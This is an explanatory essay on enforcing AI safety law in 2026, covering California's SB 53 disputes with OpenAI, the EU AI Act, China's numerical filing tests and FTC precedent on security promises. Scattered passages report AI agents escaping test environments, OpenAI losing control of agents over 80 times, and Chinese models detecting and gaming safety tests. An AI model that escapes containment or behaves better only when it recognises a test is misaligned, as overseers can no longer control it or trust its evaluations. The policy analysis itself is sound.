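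OpenAI also handled its two doubts differently. It applied the cyber safeguards as a precaution, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold in cybersecurity. It also lacked a definitive test of autonomy, but in that case it concluded that the extra safeguards weren't necessary. A framework that specified which way to decide in cases of doubt would have prevented much of this argument.

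Two more provisions of SB 53 bear on the case. The first exempts a company from penalties for a false statement about its compliance if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It does not excuse a company that failed to comply with its own framework because it honestly misread it, although a court could treat that violation as less severe. The second requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI called its explanation a clarification, which requires neither. If it was really a change, OpenAI needed to publish a revised framework as well as a sentence in a safety report.

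The 30-day rule also leaves a gap, because a developer could drop a safeguard on 1 March, launch a model on 5 March and publish the revised framework on 31 March. For 26 days after the launch, the published framework would include a safeguard the model didn't have. The Attorney General might argue that the old framework bound the company until the new one was published, but the law doesn't make this clear.

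In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. There is still no public sign of a penalty or ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 only requires a company, roughly, to pick its own plan, change it when necessary and tell the truth about it.

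### The missing risk tiers

A second accusation in September depends much less on interpretation. In May OpenAI had published a separate document for legal purposes, the Frontier Governance Framework. It commits the company to assessing each new model and giving it a tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The tier determines which safeguards the company must apply.

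Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI's safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no tiers, which anyone can check by reading them. The Midas Project counts at least three violations. The maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million, or $12 million if each of the four missing tiers counted separately for each release.

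OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its work, and the newer document showed how its practices matched particular legal requirements. This answer is reasonable for the categories that the two documents share, since OpenAI rated Astra under the Preparedness Framework and put it in the highest class for cyber risk. But the Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so the older document can't make up for the missing assessment. The omission looks worse because OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment in July.

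OpenAI could still say that it assigned the tiers privately, and that the framework required it to assign them, not publish them. That might answer the charge that it broke the framework. But SB 53 requires its public reports to summarise the assessments made under the framework and their results, so OpenAI would then have to explain why it left those results out.

No penalty seems to have followed either accusation. If vague wording were the only thing protecting developers, the missing tiers should have been much easier to punish than the disputed safeguards. But the second accusation is less than three months old, so the state may just be slow, or it may have decided that it had a better case elsewhere.

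### California's suit under older laws

On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The complaint accuses the company of testing models it knew were dangerous in an environment they could escape, and of assuring the public that it was monitoring them closely. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what SB 53 penalises. But the caption cites two much older state laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance law.

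A public nuisance claim has some advantages for the state over enforcing SB 53. SB 53's enforcement clause provides for a penalty after the fact and doesn't mention court orders. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI stop the dangerous testing. A nuisance claim also doesn't depend on what OpenAI wrote in its framework. The state can argue that the company endangered the public, and having perfectly followed a modest plan would not be a defense. The disadvantage is that "nuisance" is even less precise than most frameworks, and a judge will have to decide how it applies to software agents.

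OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has identified. That response doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI described its own testing misleadingly, though it may be a fair complaint about which company the state chose to sue.

The suit also shows how hard it is to check a developer from outside. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint says the company answered the office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI did tell the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's allegations, but OpenAI would probably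 have disputed the figure publicly if it were wrong. Very few of those cases can have met SB 53's definition of an incident, so without the subpoenas the state might never have learned the number.

Private groups can't sue for SB 53's penalty, but on 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm, and LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt further development. Private plaintiffs under that law must normally show that they lost money or property because of the challenged practice, which will be difficult for groups whose main worry is a future disaster. SB 53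 doesn't bar the suit, since it says that its duties don't limit remedies under other laws.

### The European Union's stronger version

The EU's AI Act imposes duties directly instead of relying on the developer's own safety plan, so a developer with a weak plan can follow it fully and still break the law. The duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires developers to test these models (including by attacking them), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models and the computers that run them adequately secure.

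The Act doesn't explain in detail how to do any of this. The EU AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, provides some of the detail in its voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025). Under the ten commitments in the code's safety and security chapter, a signatory adopts a "state-of-the-art" framework, says in advance what level of risk it will accept, and uses that standard to decide whether to go on developing, selling or using a model. It also sends the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market, whereas California's officials may receive nothing until launch day. The office doesn't have to approve the report.

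The Code does not require signatories to protect a model's weights if the model is less capable than one that anybody can already download. This exemption is sensible, because a thief gains little by stealing a worse model. It also means that if the best open-weight models are about a year behind the best closed ones, a company may have to guard a new model's weights under the Code for only about a year.

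Signing the Code makes it easier for a company to prove compliance. Until the EU has formal technical standards, signatories can rely on the Code to show that they meet their duties, while other companies have to show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. But the Code says that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office could find that a signatory had done everything in the Code and still left its model badly protected, though it would probably be reluctant to say so, having approved the Code.

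Most leading American developers signed in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and so did France's Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, but the duties in the Act still bind it. Signing may also have been useful for lobbying at home. OpenAI (2025) wrote to California that August, a week after announcing that it intended to sign, and urged the state to avoid duplicating the requirements of similar democratic governments.

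Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties against developers. It can demand documents and require access to a model to test it. It can also ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Refusing to hand over documents or give access to a model can bring a fine of the same size.

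The Act also has a procedure for promises like the ones Anthropic made to the Commerce Department in June. If officials find a serious systemic risk, the developer can offer commitments to reduce it, and the Commission can make those commitments binding and close the case. If the AI Office had tested Fable 5 and found that the bypass posed such a risk, Anthropic could have offered to train a new classifier and report significant jailbreaks within a week, and the Commission could have written both promises into a formal decision. Breaking either one would then have exposed Anthropic to action under that decision, without officials having to threaten a new ban.

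The Commission has had these powers for only four months, too short a time to show how firmly it will use them. It may hesitate to withdraw a model that millions of Europeans use, but it could instead impose a large fine or secure a binding commitment with a deadline.

### Do these laws reward vague and modest plans?

Under a law that penalises only broken plans, a developer whose framework says its safeguards will block 99% of a set of dangerous requests is in breach if they block 97%. A developer with a similar model that promises "appropriate safeguards" probably isn't in breach if they block 80%, although its model is much more dangerous. Companies' lawyers will notice that vague promises carry less legal risk. OpenAI's experience in 2026 could teach them the same lesson, because the Midas Project could make a much simpler accusation based on the clear tiers in OpenAI's May framework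 than on the unclear wording in its older one.

The financial incentive is small, though. If a developer thought it had a one-in-ten chance of missing its 99% target, and the state always imposed the maximum penalty, its expected penalty under SB 53 would be $100,000 per model. It could easily spend more than that on lawyers to make the wording vaguer. Lawsuits and bad press would cost more than the penalty and probably have more influence on what companies write. The EU's fines would make the same one-in-ten chance worth worrying about, but a vague plan protects a developer less there because the Commission can ask whether the safeguards were adequate.

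One developer may have promised less because of such a law. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after it became illegal in California for developers to break their own frameworks. The law had made leaving the promise in its framework legally riskier, but the company gave other reasons for the change and might well have made it anyway.

Supporters of SB 53 reply, fairly persuasively, that its main purpose is to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could lock in bad policies, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. Requiring companies to publish their practices lets legislators learn which practices work before making them compulsory. On this view, even a vague framework is useful evidence, because it shows that a company won't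 commit itself. Two contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and developers like being trusted to design their own rules, but neither fact shows that the argument is wrong.

Requiring companies to publish their safety frameworks helps only if somebody acts on the evidence. In 2025, before any American law required companies to publish a framework, researchers scored 12 of them and found that most had little substance. Legislators have therefore had evidence for a year on whether developers set vague thresholds.

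SB 53 also gives the Attorney General a little room to challenge a plan with almost no content. The penalty applies to a company that fails to publish a "compliant document", and a compliant framework has to describe how the company defines its thresholds. A framework with no thresholds might fail that test, although one that promised to watch for "severe" capabilities would probably pass. Ziosi treats the right level of detail as one of the choices California still has to make, and New York's new office will face the same choice.

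Two changes would remove much of the incentive without telling developers how to build their models. A state could require developers to name, for each threshold, the test that shows whether a model has crossed it, and to publish any change to their frameworks before launching a model that relies on the change. Companies would still choose their own thresholds, and some would set them very high, but outsiders would see them before the model was on sale. Companies also could no longer wait until launch day to decide what their frameworks meant.

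### What Congress might do

A federal law could strengthen these state laws or replace them. Barmann notes that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November, even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

Anthropic had also been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill. Under the draft, organisations that evaluate models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

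This would have protected Anthropic in June, because a judge would probably not have found an imminent catastrophe in a report of one bypass. Requiring officials to persuade a judge also addresses the complaint that the June order lacked a standard. But the protection would mean little if the Commerce Department could send another export letter instead.

The word "imminent" is the weak point. If testers find that a new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, the danger is very serious but not clearly imminent, because the attack might come a year later or never. The problem is worse for an open-weight model, because the government would have to act before the release, when it would have the least evidence that somebody was about to misuse it. A test based on the severity and reversibility of the harm, as well as how soon it might come, would suit these cases better.

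The draft would also override some state laws. SB 53 gives way to any federal law that preempts it, so a broad enough clause could end California's power to penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. Developers' frameworks would then become voluntary again unless Congress created an equivalent duty. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

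## China's registration of AI services: release conditions with numerical tests

Chinese regulators set some numerical thresholds themselves, while California's law lets developers choose their own. Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must test the model on at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must contain no forbidden content. This requirement is far easier to check than Anthropic's unquantified promise to "address" security risks. But the questions are mostly about politics, discrimination and people's rights, so a model could pass even if it is very good at breaking into computer systems.

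### From assessment to filing number

The rules come from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other central regulators on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). They apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a model used only by a company's own staff, as Anthropic's Model 2 was in August.

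Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment and a filing for any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which could describe almost any popular chatbot. The procedure has four main steps:

1. The provider tests its training data, model and safeguards against a technical standard, or pays an outside assessor to do it.
2. It writes a report with a result and evidence for each provision. If it did the assessment itself, the company's legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal parts must sign.
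3. It applies through the local cyberspace office, and the CAC completes the filing.
4. After launch, it displays the model's name and filing number where users can see them, and assesses the model again after important updates.

An app that calls a model with an existing filing needs only a lighter registration with the local office. Formally, the system requires a filing rather than a license, but Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) calls it a release gate, which seems right for any service that can't lawfully launch without a filing number.

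### Thirty-one risks and three tests

The standards committee TC260 published the first technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says TC260-003 set a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the same main figures. Some of the companies assessed against it helped draft it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud.

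CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, lists the standard's 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to promoting pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as infringing copyright, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

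The provider builds three banks of questions and draws a random sample from each.

| Test | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

For the first test, people mark one sample and software marks another, and the model has to reach 90% on both.

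Suppose a company tests a new chatbot. People find 912 of 1,000 answers clean, and software finds 905 of 1,000 clean, so the chatbot passes the first test, which requires at least 900. It also refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse, but it fails because it refuses 18 of the 300 it should answer, or 6%. The company retrains it to refuse less often. The chatbot then refuses only 12 of the questions it should answer, but it fails again because it refuses only 284 of those it should refuse, one short of the 285 required.

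The 90% threshold is stricter than it looks. It allows one answer in ten to contain something forbidden, but it applies to the model's output before any filtering, and the test questions are meant to draw out forbidden content, unlike most users' questions. Providers must also screen what users type and suspend service to those who keep entering forbidden material.

The limit on refusals stops a company from passing by blocking nearly everything. Anthropic's promises have no such limit. The bank of questions a model should answer has to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot can't refuse every political question. It has to answer without saying anything on the list of risks.

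### How firm the numbers are

All three pass marks are requirements in the first document, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The 2025 standard keeps the 90% figure in its main text but moves the refusal rates to an appendix "for reference". The main text requires only that a model refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. Under the 2024 document, providers were also to act against a user who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day, while the 2025 standard lets each provider choose the limit.

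The standard as a whole is also officially "recommended", according to the catalogue entry *Cybersecurity technology* (2025). But it supports the filing process, so a company that needs a filing number has good reason to follow it.

Failing a test doesn't necessarily end an application. Under the 2024 document, a provider that missed a requirement could show that another measure worked equally well, or describe how it planned to meet the requirement later. The assessment report's overall conclusion would then be that the service "partially" met the requirements. The document doesn't say whether officials should refuse such an application.

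The provider can also influence its score, because it writes the questions. The standard requires at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 for each of the other 14, for a total of 1,130. In a bank of the minimum size, 2,000 questions, the provider can choose the subjects of the remaining 870, and nothing obvious stops it from choosing easy ones.

A single score for all the risks can hide a serious weakness. The closest heading for advice on making a poison is probably "endangerment of the physical or mental health of another", which needs only 20 questions out of 2,000. A sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them. A model that answered all ten dangerously would lose one percentage point, and could still pass comfortably if it did well on the rest.

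Random sampling also means that a model that should fail can pass by chance. A model that refuses 470 of the 500 questions it should refuse has a true refusal rate of 94% and ought to fail, but it has roughly a one-in-six chance of passing on a random sample of 300. If the company drew five samples and reported only the best, without disclosing the others, it would pass about 60% of the time. Officials could reduce this problem by drawing the sample themselves or by using questions the company has never seen.

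### Cyberattack and loss of control

The 2024 document mentioned some of the risks that alarmed US officials in 2026, but set no tests for them. It told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard has no equivalent passage in its main text or its list of risks.

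Some dangerous answers might still count as failures, since the list includes promoting terrorism and "other content prohibited by laws". The standard also has several provisions on computer security, such as checking a model for backdoors and keeping the training system separate from the one that serves users. These protect the service from attackers but don't measure whether the model could help someone attack a power grid, or attack one on its own without being prompted.

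Chinese authorities have discussed such risks elsewhere. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the concern to a safety framework of September 2024, which warned that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. Version 2.0, released a year later, contains more than 30 measures, including ways to return a model to an earlier version, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Wagner and Lindblad's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered version 3.0 in September 2026.

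Rules for AI agents have become more specific too. In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines telling developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. A major standards body has also published a 90-page report mapping 11 threats from agents and proposing eight new standards, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. In July the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models, but the concerns mentioned in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) are data leaks and false answers.

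None of these moves seems to have added a pass mark for cyberattack or loss of control to the filing test. DeepSeek has gone further on its own. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that on 3 December the company published a policy covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Downloadable weights don't include the filters that run on a company's servers, so DeepSeek promises to switch those filters off when it tests any model it plans to release openly.

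DeepSeek's policy sorts models into three tiers in each area of risk. The lowest tier is for models less capable than the best open-weight model, and DeepSeek can release their weights after ordinary safety tests. Models in the middle tier match or beat the best open-weight model and need further analysis and approval from an internal ethics committee. The top tier is for models that match the best closed ones, and DeepSeek will release their weights only if the remaining risk is well below its red lines.

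DeepSeek's voluntary promise covers what the state's test leaves out, but its lowest threshold depends on what competitors have released. If another company released the weights of a model that was excellent at hacking, DeepSeek could release a slightly weaker one without asking its committee.

### How many services have filed, and who gets punished

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 apps had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Foreign companies can also complete a filing. Apple has one for its AI service and extended it to tablets and laptops in November, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

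These totals are weak evidence of how strict the process is, because the CAC's announcement doesn't give the number of applications it rejected or sent back. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reported a total of 1,112 at the end of August. The CAC added 133 in the next two months, which gives exactly 1,245, so either no service lost its filing in that time or the running total doesn't subtract removals.

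The Measures leave penalties to existing laws, including those on cybersecurity and personal data. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, officials can issue a warning and order a correction, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. In June 2025 the CAC reported that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a campaign whose targets included services that had never filed. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026, driven by rules on labelling AI-generated content and on particular sectors.

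There is no obvious public case of officials punishing a filed service because its model scored below 90%. That could mean filed models stay above the mark, officials ask privately for corrections, or nobody retests the models often. A missing filing number or label is much easier to spot than a falling pass rate. CSET considers it "unclear how enforceable" the stricter parts of the standard are, given fierce competition among Chinese developers.

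### What outsiders have found

Outsiders can't check the scores either. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the developers published model-specific safety results for only 31 of them, and for only nine at or before launch. Companies may have tested the others privately, and those that filed a service presumably did. But although the pass mark is public, they sent their results to officials rather than publishing them.

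The content rules, or the wider censorship behind them, seem to shape what models tell users. Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, tested Chinese models on 967 sensitive topics. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers only 17% to 41% of the time, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. It's unclear how much of this is due to the filing test rather than China's other speech rules, and Aleph Alpha competes with these developers. Still, many answers that Aleph Alpha counted as failures would probably pass under the Chinese standard.

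The evidence on loss of control is less favorable to Beijing. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. A bank of questions about forbidden content, however large, would not have revealed that ability.

Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the lab Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within months. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, one that reaches a 95% refusal rate in an assessment may refuse less often in ordinary use.

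### Training to the test, and the case for a floor

A model's test score can overstate its safety even if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. The 2025 standard suggests building a bank of risky questions, using it to improve the model, and then testing again. This is good engineering if the final test uses different questions. Otherwise, the model may learn to refuse a particular question about explosives but still answer a reworded version. The standard also calls for monthly updates to the question banks, but these help only if the new questions are really different.

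The best defence of the Chinese test is that it sets a minimum standard. The purpose stated in the standard's introduction is to establish "safety baselines", which can be useful even if they miss the most sophisticated failures. Without the test, a small company in a hurry might launch a chatbot that nobody had checked for leaks of personal data or encouragement of violence. To file, the company has to write questions, mark at least a thousand answers by hand and put senior people's names on the result. California's law has no comparable requirement for small developers.

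That defence is fairly convincing for the harms on the list but much weaker for cyberattacks, where a filing number could falsely reassure a hospital choosing a model. Regulators could easily improve the test by setting a separate pass mark for each risk and adding questions that ask for malware. But a refusal rate would measure only how often the model declines to help, not what it can do once someone gets past its safeguards or downloads its weights. To measure that, testers would have to give the model real systems to attack in a sealed environment, which takes much more skill and computing power than marking 1,000 answers.

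## Earlier security promises tested by courts and fines

No American court seems to have ruled yet on whether an AI developer broke a security promise. Companies in other industries have made such promises to the US government for more than twenty years, and two agencies have tried to enforce them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, relies on orders that a judge can enforce. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, negotiates private agreements and enforces them itself. In 2018 the FTC lost a case because its order was too vague. In 2024 CFIUS announced a $60 million penalty for breaking a promise that was about as vague, judging by its public description.

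### The leaked file at LabMD

LabMD tested patients' samples for cancer. In 2005 somebody, probably the billing manager, broke company policy by installing LimeWire, a program for swapping music files, on the manager's work computer. The manager had set the program to share everything in one folder. From July 2007 to May 2008 that folder held a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of 9,300 people, which made the file available to a network with at least two million users online at any moment.

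Tiversa, a data-security firm, downloaded the file in February 2008 and tried to sell LabMD help with the leak. In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Tjoflat (2018) recounts that Tiversa falsely told LabMD that other people were searching for and downloading the file. LabMD declined the offer, and in 2009 Tiversa arranged for the FTC to get the file.

The FTC's 2013 complaint covered much more than LimeWire. The agency accused LabMD of failing to provide "reasonable and appropriate" security and listed the measures the company lacked, from staff training to updates for old operating systems. An administrative judge dismissed the case because the FTC hadn't shown that these failures had harmed consumers or were likely to. In 2016 the FTC's commissioners overruled him and ordered LabMD to keep a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information for at least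 twenty years. LabMD had stopped operating by then, so it had no customers to reassure by settling, and it appealed.

### The imagined contempt hearing

In June 2018 the federal appeals court in Atlanta threw out the order. Writing for three judges, Tjoflat assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice, which the FTC has the power to stop. He then worked through what would happen if a judge tried to enforce the order.

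Suppose LabMD adopts a new security programme, and the FTC thinks it should have included another measure, which Tjoflat calls "x". This measure might be a second login code sent to employees' phones. The FTC asks a judge to hold LabMD in contempt. To win, the FTC must show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, that LabMD disobeyed the order.

LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need x, and the FTC's equally qualified expert disagrees. The judge checks the order, but it doesn't mention x. The judge therefore has no basis for preferring either expert and can't find clear and convincing evidence that LabMD disobeyed the order, so the FTC loses.

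The judge could instead tell LabMD to add x. But that would change the order at a hearing meant only to decide whether LabMD had violated it. If x was not enough, the FTC would come back to ask for y, and then z. Tjoflat compared the eventual result to making the FTC LabMD's chief executive and the court its operating officer.

The court also worried about fair notice. In 2018 a company that broke an FTC order faced a fine of up to $41,484 for each violation, or for each day of a continuing one, so a 90-day violation could cost about $3.7 million. Tjoflat thought penalties of this size for breaking an imprecise order might deny a company due process.

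Judges and juries routinely decide what is reasonable, usually after hearing experts disagree. But in a negligence case, they decide whether a careless person should pay for harm already done, and a slight balance of evidence is enough. Contempt punishes disobedience, so it matters more that the command was clear. This argument is persuasive for close calls like the one Tjoflat imagined, but it seems weaker for gross failures. If LabMD had left patients' records on LimeWire for another year, it would have struggled to find a qualified expert to call that reasonable.

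Tjoflat described an order that a court could easily have enforced. It would have required LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs, which a technician could check in an afternoon. But the order would not have addressed another weakness alleged in the complaint, that LabMD let employees send patients' information to their personal email accounts.

The court did not decide whether LabMD's security had been unfair. It also avoided what Sullivan & Cromwell's *Eleventh Circuit vacates FTC cease and desist order* calls the central question, whether the FTC can act against poor security that has caused consumers no tangible harm. The decision binds only the federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, although judges elsewhere can follow it. Still, if a judge copied Anthropic's June promise to "address security risks" into an order word for word, the order would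 probably fail for the same reason as the order against LabMD.

### How the FTC rewrote its orders

The FTC changed its approach within a year or so. Andrew Smith, who ran its consumer-protection bureau, wrote in *New and improved FTC data security orders* (2020) that seven orders from 2019 had three new features, partly because of the LabMD decision.

The orders named specific safeguards to address the failures in each complaint, such as encryption, yearly staff training, or a system for installing software updates. They also set stricter requirements for the outside assessors who review a company's programme every two years. Assessors had to identify the evidence behind their conclusions, including interviews and samples they had chosen themselves, and keep their papers for the FTC to inspect. The FTC could reject an assessor and make the company hire another. A senior officer had to certify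 to the FTC each year that the company was complying.

The certificate matters because an executive who signs it without checking risks personally making a false statement to the government, and so will probably want to see the test results first.

Randal Milch, a former general counsel of Verizon, and Sam Bieler were not convinced that the new orders solved the legal problem. In *A New Decade and New Cybersecurity Orders at the FTC*, Milch and Bieler (2020) point out that the word "reasonable" had almost vanished from the orders, but that the orders required the listed safeguards only "at a minimum". A company that adopted every listed safeguard could still be unsure what else the FTC wanted. If the FTC asked a judge to punish the company for omitting an unlisted safeguard, opposing experts would again argue in court about whether it was required.

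That seems right about the unlisted safeguards, but the listed ones are an improvement because a judge can tell whether a company encrypted its customers' Social Security numbers. A similar order for AI might require a developer to test its models' hacking abilities only on computers that aren't connected to the internet. It would be easy to apply and might have prevented some of the 2026 break-ins, but it wouldn't cover a model that caused damage in some other way.

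Courts have had few chances to decide whether these orders are too vague to enforce. By Milch and Bieler's count, companies had consented to all but one of the FTC's cybersecurity orders since 2002, and companies routinely give up their right to appeal when they settle. A vague order can therefore last for twenty years without a judge reading it closely. If the FTC later tried to punish a company for violating its order, the company might still be able to argue that the order was too vague, but it would have to risk a large fine to test that argument.

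### Do the assessments find failures?

There is no good public count of how often the FTC's assessors find serious weaknesses. The best-known case is discouraging. Facebook had been under an FTC privacy order since 2012. In 2017, the accounting firm it paid to assess its privacy controls reported that the controls had worked effectively over the previous two years. During those two years, Facebook had learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained Facebook users' data through an outside developer's app. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty in a settlement with the FTC for breaking the order.

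This is one famous failure, and outsiders don't know how many weaknesses assessors have found that companies then quietly fixed. But the design of the old assessments made failures like this more likely. According to Fenwick's *FTC toughening stance on data security*, assessors used to certify that a company's programme was working with "sufficient effectiveness". An assessor with that task may stop once there is enough evidence to sign. The newer orders forbid the company to mislead assessors and require them to look for gaps, so they can't easily submit a report that lists none.

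The company still chooses and pays the assessor, as the factories did in Gujarat before researchers changed the rules there. The FTC's veto should help, but only if its staff use it. Smith had some evidence that senior managers' attention reduces breaches. In a study he cited, companies with a technology or security chief in top management were about 35% less likely to report a breach. But companies that promote such a person may already care more about security, so the study doesn't show that a yearly signature would have the same effect.

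### When a promise becomes a claim to customers

The law also forbids deceptive practices, so the FTC can judge a company's security against the company's own claims without having to define good security. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a statement is deceptive if it concerns something that matters to consumers' decisions and is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably.

The FTC's first big security case of this kind was against Microsoft in 2002, over Passport, which stored people's login and payment details. Milch and Bieler recount that the FTC accused Microsoft of lacking reasonable security measures despite telling customers otherwise. The settlement required Microsoft to stop misrepresenting its security and to build a "reasonably designed" programme. After LabMD, a judge might refuse to enforce the programme requirement. The ban on misrepresentation should still be enforceable,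 because a judge can compare Microsoft's statements with its conduct.

Suppose an AI developer advertises that it monitors every session in which its agents work unsupervised, but its logs show that it monitored only 60% of them. To show deception, the FTC wouldn't have to prove that monitoring every session was necessary, or even sensible. If the developer had claimed to monitor only 60% of sessions, the claim wouldn't have been deceptive, even though its security would have been the same.

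The FTC expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it. Anthropic's 99% figure for its new classifier covers only the technique in Amazon's report. If a salesperson shortened it to "blocks 99% of jailbreaks", the claim would be false even though the test was sound.

Promises about the future are harder to prove deceptive. A developer that says in September that it will hire an auditor, and hasn't by January, may just have been slow. The promise was deceptive if the developer never meant to keep it. The FTC also has a good case if a company drops a practice but leaves the promise on its website, because customers will read it as describing what the company does now.

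Even if the FTC wins a case over a company's first deceptive statement, the result is normally an order, and heavy daily fines follow only if the company violates that order. The statement must also mislead consumers, so the FTC would probably find it easier to rely on Anthropic's published list of commitments than on the company's promises to the Commerce Department.

### The 2026 inquiry into AI developers

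The FTC is now examining what leading AI developers have said about safety. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 30 September 2026) reported that an investigation the agency had opened earlier that year covered OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR.

On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the subpoenas ask for records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and documents about privacy policies. This combination suggests the FTC is considering a deception case, for which it would need to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. The FTC uses subpoenas to gather evidence, so they don't mean it has found a violation.

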